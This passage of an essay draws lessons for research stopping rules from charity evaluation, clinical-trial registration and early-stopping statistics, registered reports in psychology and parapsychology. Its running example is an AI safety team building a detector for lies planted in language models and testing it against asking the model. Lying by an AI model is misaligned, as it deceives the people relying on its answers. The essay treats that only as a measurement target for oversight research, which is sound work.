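GiveWell, Evidence Action's most important evaluator, judged the charity separately from the programme and said it had more confidence in the charity because of its openness. In September 2018, about two months after the charity began discussing the poor results with GiveWell, Evidence Action (2018) announced a $5 million grant from GiveWell to the incubator. GiveWell may have decided on the grant before it knew the results, but it kept supporting the charity for years afterwards. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* recommended another grant for the charity's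 deworming work in March 2024, and GiveWell announced a further $1.4 million for that work in 2025. These grants do not show whether the charity's total income rose or fell.

The charity still stood to lose money by closing No Lean Season, which had more than two years' funding left in November 2018. GiveWell planned to redirect its share of whatever remained to the charity's deworming programme, then recommend that Good Ventures, a foundation it works closely with, cut its next deworming grant by the same amount. If $2 million was left over, deworming would receive $2 million from the closed programme and $2 million less from the foundation, so the charity as a whole would have $2 million less than if it had kept No Lean Season going. GiveWell had a good reason for this plan, since it wanted to fund deworming according to need. A funder that wants grantees to close failing projects could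 let them keep at least part of the leftover money.

### What an organisation with one research method could copy

A safety organisation built around one method cannot easily acquire programmes that reach 280 million people. But it can negotiate grants that fund its goal and its staff, so that it can spend any remaining money on another method. It can tell its main funder about a bad result before it can explain that result. It can also set aside enough money to finish a decisive test, even if it decides to abandon the method before the test ends, so that other groups learn the result.

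Evidence Action's decision to test the programme with other people running it may be the most useful thing to copy. In 2008 the research team itself surveyed households and offered the loans. In 2017 RDRS did this work while the researchers kept their distance, and problems appeared that they would have fixed without thinking. The team with the lie detector could give it to outside engineers with written instructions, randomly assign some models to the detector and others to a simple baseline, and count how many planted lies each method catches.

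A safety research method is harder to test than the offer of a bus fare. The researchers in Bangladesh could ask thousands of households whether somebody had left home and have an answer within months. A safety team may have only a handful of models to test, and these resemble one another far more than villages do. The team also has to rely on substitutes for real lies, such as planted ones, which may be easier to catch.

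The loan also changed little between trials, whereas researchers usually alter a method after every failure and can then say that the latest version is untested. A team can limit this by keeping one version unchanged for a full trial and agreeing beforehand how many revised versions it will test before it stops.

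## Clinical trials: registration and stopping rules fixed in advance

Evidence Action's researchers registered their analysis plan for No Lean Season, but the charity had not said what result would end the programme. Researchers who run large drug trials usually do both. They enter the trial's main outcome in a public registry, and they state in the protocol, the trial's detailed plan, when somebody will review the results and which results would stop the trial early. Medicine has used these practices long enough for their weaknesses to be well known.

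ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000. A committee of leading medical journals then announced that its members would publish trials that began after 1 July 2005 only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A 2007 American law and a 2016 rule require researchers to register many trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. Researchers must also post a summary of the results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the main outcome.

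### From 17 successes in 30 to 2 in 25

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure on which a trial is meant to be judged, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

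Registration could have this effect because a researcher who measures many outcomes and picks the primary one afterwards can usually find one that improved. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers could have called that measure the primary outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 trials would have looked successful, which is close to the earlier rate.

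The timing fits less well than it first appears, because 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when there was no registry. Their researchers committed themselves before publication, but some may already have seen part of the data by then.

Around 2000, ordinary care for heart patients also improved, and the NHLBI became directly involved in running most of the trials. Better care left less for a new treatment to add, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the fall. Two other explanations look weaker. The later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival instead of a placebo, and nearly all of them had some support from industry, which should have made good results more likely.

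Later trials may also have succeeded less often because their targets were harder, but this cannot explain the whole fall in the success rate. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of arteries, while most of the later trials counted heart attacks or deaths. Yet among trials that counted illness or death, roughly 7 of 14 early ones succeeded, compared with only 1 of 21 later ones.

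Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period rules out changes over time as an explanation for any difference. *Association between trial registration and positive study findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) compared 1,122 trials published in December 2012. Results were positive in 52.1% of registered trials and 60.9% of unregistered ones. After adjusting for size, funding and some aspects of design, registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive (95% confidence interval 2% to 22%). The paper described this as "little evidence of a difference".

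In *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) compared effect sizes in trials that addressed the same medical question. Trials registered late or not at all tended to show larger benefits. The ratio of their odds ratios to those of trials registered in advance was 0.81, so if the trials registered in advance gave an odds ratio of 0.80, the others would give about 0.65. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes 1, meaning no difference.

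The two studies have similar results, although they sound as if they disagree. Both point to a modest effect that could be close to zero. Two smaller comparisons also found slightly fewer positive results among registered trials, though neither difference was statistically significant. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* reports positive results in 67% of registered trials and 73% of unregistered ones. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?*, on acupuncture, reports 53% and 56%. Researchers who register may also be more careful in other ways, so even the modest effect may not all be due to registration. These figures don't suggest that a registry alone could cut the success rate from 57% to 8%.

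### Switched outcomes

Registration may do so little partly because researchers can register one outcome and report another. In 2015 a team at Oxford took all 67 trial articles that five leading medical journals published over six weeks and compared each with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, reporting guidelines that allow researchers to change outcomes as long as they say so.

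Fifty-eight of the 67 trials (87%) broke the guidelines in some way. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying they were new. A trial in this group had about 12 planned secondary outcomes. A useless drug given 12 independent tests at the 5% level would pass at least one 46% of the time (1 − 0.95¹²).

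The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters they received.

Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* disagreed with the whole approach, writing that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones and that specifying them in advance is "not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but it is a reason to declare a change, and Goldacre and colleagues objected only to undeclared changes. Two journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, although their articles included outcomes that had not been planned. The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the Oxford team one to seven hours per trial.

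The 87% figure probably overstates the problem, because the team counted any undeclared discrepancy, however small, and did not judge whether it changed a trial's conclusions. Most primary outcomes, which matter most, were reported properly. Still, the team found one trial with three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol from the same period, which would let researchers choose whichever set suited the results.

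### Results that never appear

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the reporting law had no results in the registry after the deadline. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The FDA did not say which years it had examined, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*. The agency's commissioner accused companies of suppressing bad results, but we cannot tell from the 29.6% figure whether the missing results are worse than the published ones.

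According to the FDA, a researcher who ignores a formal notice for 30 days can be fined up to $10,000 a day. But a July 2026 copy of the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page listed only eight notices since 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters, sent in October.

European regulators have done no better. A law that took effect in 2022 requires results within 12 months of a trial's end. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* covers the first 234 trials that fell due. Researchers reported 116 on time and 20 late, and published no meaningful results for the other 98. Bruckner's team also found 47 supposed results documents that nobody had checked and that left out some of the main outcomes, the number of participants, or both. The European Medicines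 Agency's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026) promises reminders, better monitoring and published counts, but does not mention fines.

A legal duty to post results still seems to help. In a sample of trials of one class of diabetes drugs, *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found results for 110 of the 124 trials covered by the American law, but for only 177 of the other 687. Industry funding may explain part of this gap, because industry-funded trials were about four times as likely to have posted results as other trials.

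The law also has large gaps, such as its exemptions for phase I drug trials and studies of behaviour. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing results. An AI safety organisation that registers its experiments voluntarily will face even less pressure to report the results, so it should name somebody outside the team to compare each registry entry with what the team publishes. This would take only a few hours per study.

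### Why repeated looks mislead

Registration commits researchers to a measure, but they can still mislead themselves by choosing when to stop. If they test a useless drug at the 5% significance level and analyse the results once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of a false success. If they analyse the data five times as patients accumulate, and stop as soon as a result is significant, the chance rises to about 14%. With ten analyses, it is about 19%.

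This happens because the apparent effect of a useless drug drifts up and down by chance, and an investigator who may stop at any look will sometimes stop at a high point. Five tests on separate data would give at least one false success 23% of the time. The figure for repeated looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results resemble one another.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a popular solution in 1979. Let *Z* be the estimated effect divided by its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty. A single test at the 5% level requires *Z* to be at least 1.96 in either direction. With five equally spaced looks, O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires

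*Z* ≥ 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

at look number *k*.

| Look | Share of the data | *Z* needed to stop | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.04 |

The overall chance of a false success stays at 5%. At the first look the evidence must be very strong, because a few lucky patients can create the appearance of a large effect. By the last look the threshold is only slightly stricter than usual, so the investigators lose very little by looking early.

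Trials that stop early can overstate a drug's effect even when the stopping boundary is strict. A trial designed with 90% power can stop at the second look only if the observed effect is more than one and a half times the effect it was designed to detect. If the drug works exactly as well as the trial's designers expected, the published estimate from a trial that stops at that look will be at least 50% too high.

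In 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 424 complete trials with 91 trials of the same questions that had stopped early because the treatment appeared to work. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the complete ones. If the complete trials found that a drug reduced deaths by 20%, the stopped ones would typically find a reduction of about 43%. The gap was largest for stopped trials with fewer than 500 deaths or other relevant events.

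Steven Goodman and other statisticians objected that this comparison overstates the problem. If trials with lucky results tend to stop early, the trials that run to the end will be slightly unlucky on average, and the true effect lies between the two groups' results. This is a good argument for combining all the trials, but it does not help a reader who has only a trial that stopped early.

Stopping a trial early also loses information about other outcomes. PREVENT, one of the two successes among Kaplan and Irvin's later trials, stopped early because its treatment was making blood clots less likely to return. It found no significant effect on deaths, but might have found one with the full follow-up.

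### Stopping because success is out of reach

A trial can also stop for futility, when it is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. Investigators often judge this by conditional power, the chance that the finished trial will succeed given the results so far.

Imagine that 100 patients each try an old pill and a new one and say which they prefer. The investigators hope that 65% will prefer the new pill, and will call the trial a success if at least 60 of the 100 do. Halfway through, only 22 of 50 patients have preferred it. The trial can now succeed only if at least 38 of the remaining 50 do. If the original hope was right and each patient has a 65% chance of preferring the new pill, the probability of this is

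the sum, for *k* from 38 to 50, of C(50, *k*) × 0.65*ᵏ* × 0.35⁵⁰⁻*ᵏ* ≈ 7%,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* patients from 50. If patients continue to prefer the new pill only 44% of the time, the chance is practically zero.

The 7% figure is more useful because it gives the new pill the benefit of the doubt. A committee that stops when this figure falls below, say, 10% will rarely abandon a pill as good as the investigators had hoped, since such a pill would do this badly by the halfway point in well under 1% of trials. The results so far give a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 58% for the share of patients who prefer the new pill, which rules out the hoped-for 65% but not a slight preference for the new pill.

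Supporters of a treatment may not accept a futility verdict. AIM-HIGH, another trial on Kaplan and Irvin's list, tested whether niacin prevented heart attacks and strokes by raising "good" cholesterol, and stopped for futility in 2011. *Niacin Alternatives for Dyslipidemia* gives several explanations that would preserve the hypothesis: the placebo contained some niacin, many patients had taken niacin before, and the shortened trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. These objections were reasonable, so AIM-HIGH was at least partly inconclusive about the hypothesis. In 2014 a far larger trial, with more than 25,000 patients, also found no significant benefit from a niacin drug, and it found more serious side effects.

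### The people who see the results first

In a large trial, an independent data monitoring committee normally decides whether the results have reached a stopping boundary. The committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians who have no part in running the trial and no financial interest in the treatment. A separate statistician shows the committee the results for each group of patients, while the investigators see at most the combined figures.

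Investigators who knew that a treatment was doing badly might enrol different patients, lose interest or look for reasons to change the analysis. The committee can see the results without affecting the trial in these ways. Its members also lose very little if the trial ends, so they have almost none of the private benefit from continuing that misled managers in the drug-company model.

The committee only advises, and whoever is responsible for the trial makes the decision. The boundaries are also only guidelines, and the committee may take side effects or the results of another trial into account. But a sponsor that ignores a recommendation to stop must be ready to explain its decision to patients, regulators and perhaps a court.

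### CAST: drugs that worked and killed people

In the 1980s, doctors knew that patients who had extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely on the assumption that this would save lives. The NHLBI funded the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987 to test this assumption. Some doctors disliked the idea of a trial because it would deny the drugs to patients given a placebo.

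The investigators first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on each patient until they found a drug that suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to continue with that drug or take a placebo. So by the measure doctors had been using, the drugs worked for practically everyone in the main comparison.

The investigators were so confident in the treatment that they planned a one-sided test, which checks only for benefit. The monitoring board asked for a stricter threshold for benefit and a matching boundary for harm. It asked before it had seen any results by treatment group, so nobody could accuse it of favouring one side.

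In April 1989, less than two years after enrolment began, the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The investigators' final count, published in 1991, was:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

After an average of ten months, the patients on the drugs had died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. Waiting for the planned end of the trial could have killed many more, and there was almost no chance that later results would show a benefit.

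The investigators held on to the wider theory at first. They had fewer data on moricizine, the third drug, and continued to test it in a revised trial with higher-risk patients. That trial stopped in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not receive it, and the board saw little prospect of long-term benefit. The second trial was reasonable because the drugs differed, but it led to more deaths. Because it had its own comparison group and stopping rules, it could not continue for long on belief in the theory alone.

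Kaplan and Irvin list CAST as the only one of the 30 early trials they reviewed that found harm. CAST shows that researchers could get and publish a clear negative result without a public registry if they chose a measure that mattered and let someone else see the data first.

### The parts of a stopping condition

A research programme can structure its stopping rule like a trial's. The table shows the five parts of such a rule for the lie-detector team, with invented numbers.

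| Part | In a drug trial | For the lie-detector team |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Deaths from any cause | Share of planted lies caught on models the team has not used, with false alarms on no more than 1% of honest answers |
| Threshold | A boundary for benefit, another for harm and a limit for futility | At least 10 percentage points better than asking the model whether it lied |
| Date | Looks after a fixed number of deaths | Reviews after 6 and 12 months, and a final decision after 18 |
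| Who judges | An independent monitoring committee | Three outsiders, including one who expects the baseline to win |
| What happens next | The sponsor stops the drug and the investigators publish | The team publishes within three months and its staff move to another project, for which the funder has already reserved money |

The team has to set a sample size along with the measure and threshold. Suppose the baseline catches 70% of lies and a new detector catches 80%. Showing that improvement with 80% power takes about 290 lies per technique if the two are tested on separate lies. With only 50 each, the team would probably miss the improvement and give up a good method.

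The reviews need different thresholds. At six months, a good score on a few lies should count for little, for the same reason that O'Brien and Fleming required overwhelming evidence at the first look. The twelve-month review can include a futility check. If the detector is only one point better than the baseline after a year, it must gain nine more in six months. The judges should ask what would have to happen for it to gain that much, and recommend stopping if this is unlikely even under the team's own optimistic forecast.

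Who judges whether the threshold has been met matters as much as the threshold itself. Anthropic and ARIA both judged their own cases, which made their decisions less credible. Outsiders who only advise can still have considerable influence if the organisation promises to publish their recommendation.

Teams often write a stopping condition without saying what happens after they stop, although that part makes the rest believable. If stopping costs everyone their job, the team will argue about the measure, the threshold and the date until the condition no longer applies. The condition should also cover results that fall just short of the threshold. For instance, the judges might allow one repeat with a fixed budget if they can name a fault in the first test that the team can correct.

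### Where research differs from a drug trial

Safety researchers keep changing the method they are testing, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. If they agree beforehand how many versions they will test, they can set the right threshold for each one. If they test five useless versions at the 5% level, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Testing each version at the 1% level reduces this to about 5% but requires larger tests. The team can change the method freely between formal tests, as long as it keeps the data for those tests separate. If it reuses the same data, it will gradually fit the method to the test, and adjusting the threshold cannot reliably correct for that.

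Independent judges are also much harder to find in AI safety than in medicine, which has thousands of cardiologists and statisticians with no connection to a particular trial. In a small field, the people who understand a method well enough to judge it may have helped invent it, may be working on a competing method, or may depend on the same funder. A statistician from another field could at least check whether the result has crossed the threshold, which requires no opinion about the method.

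The most serious difference between clinical trials and AI safety research is that safety research has no agreed endpoint. Everyone in CAST accepted that deaths mattered more than irregular heartbeats. Safety researchers cannot count the catastrophes that their methods prevent, so they have to measure substitutes, which can mislead them as the heartbeats did in CAST. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent months improving how well its sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations before it asked whether the autoencoders were useful. Under a strict stopping condition based on reconstruction quality, the team would have continued.

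A team can reduce this danger by asking supporters and critics of the method to agree on a measure before the work begins. They will not always agree. A critic may think planted lies are too easy to catch, while a supporter may think no current model lies in the way that matters. A funder could then pay for a short project to build a better test before funding the method for several years.

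## Psychology and parapsychology: do registered reports and registries change what is found?

Registering a clinical trial commits researchers to the outcome they will measure, but a journal can still reject their article because the result is dull. Psychologists have tried to solve this with registered reports, which a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. These articles support far fewer of their hypotheses than ordinary ones, and less biased reporting probably explains much of the difference. Preregistration without review seems to change much less. Parapsychologists, who study alleged psychic abilities, tried registered reports decades earlier. Most of their registered hypotheses failed, but they have continued to look for psychic abilities.

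### From plan to publication

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people remember faces better after a night's sleep. She sends a journal her reasons for asking, her exact hypothesis, the number of participants she needs, and her planned method and analysis. Reviewers may tell her the sample is too small, and may also ask for a positive control, such as an easy memory task that nearly everyone paying attention should pass.

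Once the journal has accepted the article in principle, she normally deposits the plan in a registry and recruits her participants.

When she has the results, she adds them to the article and reviewers read it again. They assess whether she followed the plan, whether the study passed the agreed checks and whether the data support her conclusions. The journal can reject the article if it fails on any of these points, but not because sleep made no difference or because a reviewer now doubts a method that the journal approved. She may include unplanned analyses if she labels them as exploratory.

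Early review often delays a study by several months. It also suits research with a definite hypothesis better than open-ended exploration. The journal *Cortex* began offering registered reports in 2013. By June 2021, 295 journals had adopted them, according to the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021).

### How many hypotheses the data support

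In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary articles in psychology. They reported that the data supported 44% of the hypotheses in the registered reports and 96% of those in the ordinary articles.

A random sample of ordinary articles may cover different subjects from the registered reports. To avoid this problem, O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports, mostly in psychology and health, with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period. Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, also matched by journal and year, but found only ten suitable registered reports in sport and exercise science.

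| Comparison | What it counted | Registered reports | Ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | First hypothesis | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony, psychology and health | Average share of each article's hypotheses, including partial support | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science | First hypothesis | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science | All hypotheses | 54% | 79% |

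All the differences are in the same direction, though the one for first hypotheses in sport science could easily be due to chance. The larger sport science sample is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because its 41 registered hypotheses came from the same ten articles.

Registered reports did not state their hypotheses more clearly than other articles, though O'Mahony had also expected them to because reviewers examine them so closely. In the average article of either kind, only about 68% or 69% of the hypotheses were clearly identifiable. A vague hypothesis gives its author some freedom to decide afterwards whether the data support it, even if a journal has approved the plan.

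### Could authors be choosing their doubtful hypotheses?

Researchers chose the format of these studies themselves. They may choose a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis, or when they want to repeat somebody else's experiment and expect it to fail. The data would then support a smaller share of hypotheses in registered reports even if every ordinary article were reported honestly.

Some arithmetic shows that this can't be the whole explanation. If a share *t* of the hypotheses is true, and studies have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the share that the data support should be

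0.80*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*).

Even if every hypothesis is true, this comes to only 80%. Ordinary articles could honestly reach 96% only if nearly all their hypotheses were true and their studies had about 96% power, far more than most psychology studies have. Some unsuccessful tests must therefore be missing, or must have been turned into successes by changing the analysis or hypothesis. The 44% in registered reports can be explained without either, since the formula gives 44% when 52% of the hypotheses are true.

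Attempts to repeat published findings suggest how large the distortion might be. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from articles published between 2009 and 2018, and 151 (55%) held up. If the same share held up in the ordinary articles that Scheel and colleagues examined, the data would support about 53% of the first hypotheses (0.96 × 0.55). That is within the margin of error of the 44% (about 32% to 55%). The calculation is rough, because the claims came from a wider range of subjects and a failed repeat doesn't prove that the original finding was false. But it suggests that biased reporting could explain most of the gap.

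Expert ratings suggest that worse research does not explain why registered reports support fewer hypotheses. Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and their colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary articles. Each reviewer read one paper of each kind, in random order, and judged the question and the method before seeing the results. Registered reports scored higher on average on all 19 criteria. They scored much higher on the rigour of the method and analysis, but only slightly higher on the novelty of the question.

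Half of the ordinary articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, so the difference isn't simply due to better researchers choosing the format. But the same researcher could still save their most careful work for registered reports. The Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes registered reports, also had a stake in the result. Errington, its research director, acknowledged that only a randomised trial could settle whether the format caused the difference.

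### The randomised trial

The Center's director, Brian Nosek, and his colleagues planned such a trial. Nosek (2022) made the case for it in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, and the US National Science Foundation awarded a $750,000 grant running from September 2022 to August 2026 (NSF, *Randomized Control Trial of the Registered Reports Publishing Format*).

Experiments are difficult to run in journals because journals are attached to existing practice, the logistics are hard, many articles are required and there are ethical concerns (Haber, Errington and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing the effects of a precommitment policy applied during peer review*). The Center has used the grant for two narrower experiments.

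The Center for Open Science's *Measuring the Impact of Registered Reports* describes a trial that offers researchers early access to data from a survey of about 240,000 people in 22 countries. Volunteers agree to be randomly assigned either to preregister their analysis or to submit it as a registered report. The trial fairly compares the two formats, but it doesn't include a group that works without a plan. Volunteers may also switch if their assigned route doesn't work out, and the Center mainly wants to learn how long each route takes and what researchers think of it.

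The second experiment concerns articles that already have results. In the Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project*, each manuscript for which a reviewer requests new data or analysis is randomly assigned to one of two procedures. Some authors revise as usual, while others submit a plan for the extra work. If the editor approves the plan, the journal promises to publish the article. By the end of May 2025, a pilot at seven journals had randomised 24 manuscripts, five of which had reached a final decision. The pilot showed that journals could run the procedure, but it was far too small to measure an effect on findings. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of articles with a supported main hypothesis would take about 40 articles in each group.

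Neither experiment seems to have published results yet, so the best evidence for registered reports still comes from comparisons in which researchers chose the format themselves.

### Plans that nobody reviews

Preregistration alone seems to have a smaller effect. Wiseman and Watt cite two comparisons that mixed registered reports with studies that had only a registry entry. In one, 64% of the preregistered studies had a positive result, against 79% of the others. In the second, the figures were 48% and 66%. They also cite a 2024 comparison that excluded registered reports and matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on related topics. About 68% of the results were positive in each group.

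In the 2024 comparison, every preregistered study had won a prize or a badge that went only to published articles, so the comparison missed any study that a researcher preregistered but left unpublished after finding nothing. It is therefore evidence that preregistering a plan does little to change the results in published articles, but it can't show whether registries help outsiders find unpublished results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116 in the others, so planning may have improved the research in other ways.

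Researchers often don't follow their plans, which is one reason a plan may have little effect. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson and colleagues found 385 preregistered studies, including some registered reports, in research that measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Only 92 had led to a published article, and only 15 of those articles fully matched their plans. On average, articles matched 60% of what the researchers had registered about matters such as sample size, measures and rules for excluding data.

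Clayson doesn't think this shows dishonesty. He suspects that busy researchers make small changes and don't bother to report them, especially if they think the changes won't affect the result. They may often be right, but readers can't tell which changes were harmless unless the authors disclose them. Clayson's team published its own study as a registered report and listed its departures from the plan.

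In economics, *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) examined randomised trials in the American Economic Association's registry eight to nine years after registration. In the average study, results were available for only 42% of the hypotheses. Of those results, 64% were null, so economists were willing to report many null results.

The team then ran an experiment on the authors. Some received an empty form and an email encouraging them to report what was missing. Others received a form that the team had already filled in with each hypothesis and the closest result it could find. A third group was also offered 30 hours of a research assistant's time or $1,500.

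The email and empty form produced no measurable increase in available results. The completed form raised the share of hypotheses with results by about 6 percentage points, and the share with an explanation for the missing result by about 9. Together, these increases accounted for 28% of what had been missing. Nobody accepted the money, and offering help or money had no detectable additional effect.

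The newly reported results were null about as often as the earlier ones. This suggests that the missing results weren't mainly nulls that someone wanted to hide, although authors with embarrassing results may have been less likely to reply. In about half of the explanations, authors said that the planned intervention had failed or never happened, or that they had no data. In another fifth, they said they still meant to analyse the data.

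### Parapsychology's registered reports

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in a leading journal that seemed to show that people could sense the future. Critics pointed out that his methods were much like those of other psychologists, so if they could produce evidence for something so unlikely, many ordinary findings might be wrong too. This argument helped start the reforms that led to registered reports in mainstream psychology.

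Parapsychologists had already had a similar argument. In 1974 Martin Johnson, a professor at Utrecht, proposed that researchers write their article before doing the experiment, and begin only once an editor had promised to publish it whatever the results. He and a colleague, Sybo Schouten, then founded the *European Journal of Parapsychology*. From 1976 they asked authors to submit their plans before running their studies, partly to stop the journal from becoming "a graveyard for all 'unsuccessful' studies".

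Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared the registered and unregistered articles that the journal published until 1993. An assistant removed the pages that showed which were registered, so that the people coding the results wouldn't know. The registered articles found significant support for 11 of the 131 hypotheses they tested (8.4%), compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the unregistered articles. The difference didn't seem to depend on when the studies took place, or on whether they concerned extrasensory perception or moving things with the mind.

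If psychic abilities don't exist, about 5% of the tests should still succeed by luck. If the tests were independent, there would be roughly a 6% chance of 11 or more successes out of 131. The registered articles therefore gave very little evidence for psychic abilities.

Johnson's system was looser than a modern one. Reviewers saw each article only once, before the experiment, and the journal apparently didn't keep the plans, so nobody can now check how detailed they were or whether the authors followed them. When new editors took over in 2000, the journal stopped mentioning the policy.

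### The Edinburgh registry

Jim Kennedy and Caroline Watt set up a registry for parapsychology at the University of Edinburgh in 2012, and they review the study plans that researchers submit. Researchers must say whether a study is exploratory or confirmatory (testing a definite prediction). For a confirmatory study, they must also specify, among other things, when they will exclude data and what they will accept as evidence. Kennedy and Watt asked for changes to almost every early submission. Once testing starts, researchers can't alter or withdraw the plan, and it stays on a public website.

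Wiseman and Watt compared the confirmatory studies in this registry with unregistered studies in the same journals between November 2012 and November 2025.

| | Hypotheses supported | Experiments with at least one supported hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh registry | 16 of 100 (16%) | 14 of 42 (33%) |
| Unregistered studies | 95 of 204 (46.6%) | 59 of 93 (63%) |

These results suggest that a registry works when somebody examines the plans and researchers can't hide them. This would explain why the 2024 comparison in mainstream psychology found no difference. But the Edinburgh figures include results that researchers posted on the website without publishing an article, and the 2024 comparison left such results out. Reviewing the plans may therefore have mattered less than counting the unpublished studies.

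There are other reasons for caution. Watt runs the registry and helped code the results, apparently without the blinding used in the earlier study. Sceptics may also have been keener than believers to register their experiments.

The registry has its own small file drawer of unreported studies, but outsiders can count them. Of its 53 confirmatory studies, 38 had posted results, eight had yet to report, and researchers had discontinued five. Wiseman and Watt don't account for the other two.

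Even so, 16% is well above 5%. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, 16 or more successes in 100 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts. The missing studies don't easily explain the result either. If the 15 without results had tested another 40 hypotheses, all unsuccessfully, the total would be 16 out of 140, or 11%. A rate that high would still happen by chance only about once in 500 attempts.

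Wiseman and Watt don't take this as good evidence of psychic ability. A registered plan can't stop a participant from picking up ordinary clues, repair faulty randomisation or rule out fraud. These objections are reasonable, but they also mean a believer can read the registry's results as encouraging.

### Why the field carried on

Parapsychologists don't seem to have given up their central claim. The Edinburgh registry still receives new studies, and unregistered studies published since the registry opened report support for nearly half of their hypotheses. In a 2018 review in *American Psychologist*, Etzel Cardeña concluded that the evidence favoured the reality of psychic phenomena. Arthur Reber and James Alcock replied that the claims could not be true whatever the data appeared to show, and an experiment can't settle a dispute between these two positions.

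In 2023, Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published a registered report that put Bem's work to an unusually severe test. They repeated his first experiment with more than 2,000 people, using a design that both believers and sceptics had helped to create. Bem's participants had guessed correctly about 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The new participants were right 49.9% of the time. This was a clear negative result for that experiment, but parapsychologists can still cite many other experiments.

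An example with invented numbers shows why a believer can accept one failure after another. The believer starts out 90% sure that psychic abilities exist. If the abilities are strong and reliable, a good experiment should detect them 80% of the time. If they don't exist, it will seem to detect them 5% of the time. Each failure multiplies the odds that they exist by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, so three failures in a row bring the believer's confidence below 10%.

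Suppose instead that the believer thinks the abilities are so faint and erratic that an experiment detects them only 20% of the time. Each failure then multiplies the odds by 0.80 ÷ 0.95, and it takes 26 failures in a row to have the same effect. Successes such as the 16 in the Edinburgh registry would cancel many of the failures. The believer isn't reasoning badly in either case. The difference comes from how much the theory predicts, and a registered report doesn't require a theory to predict much.

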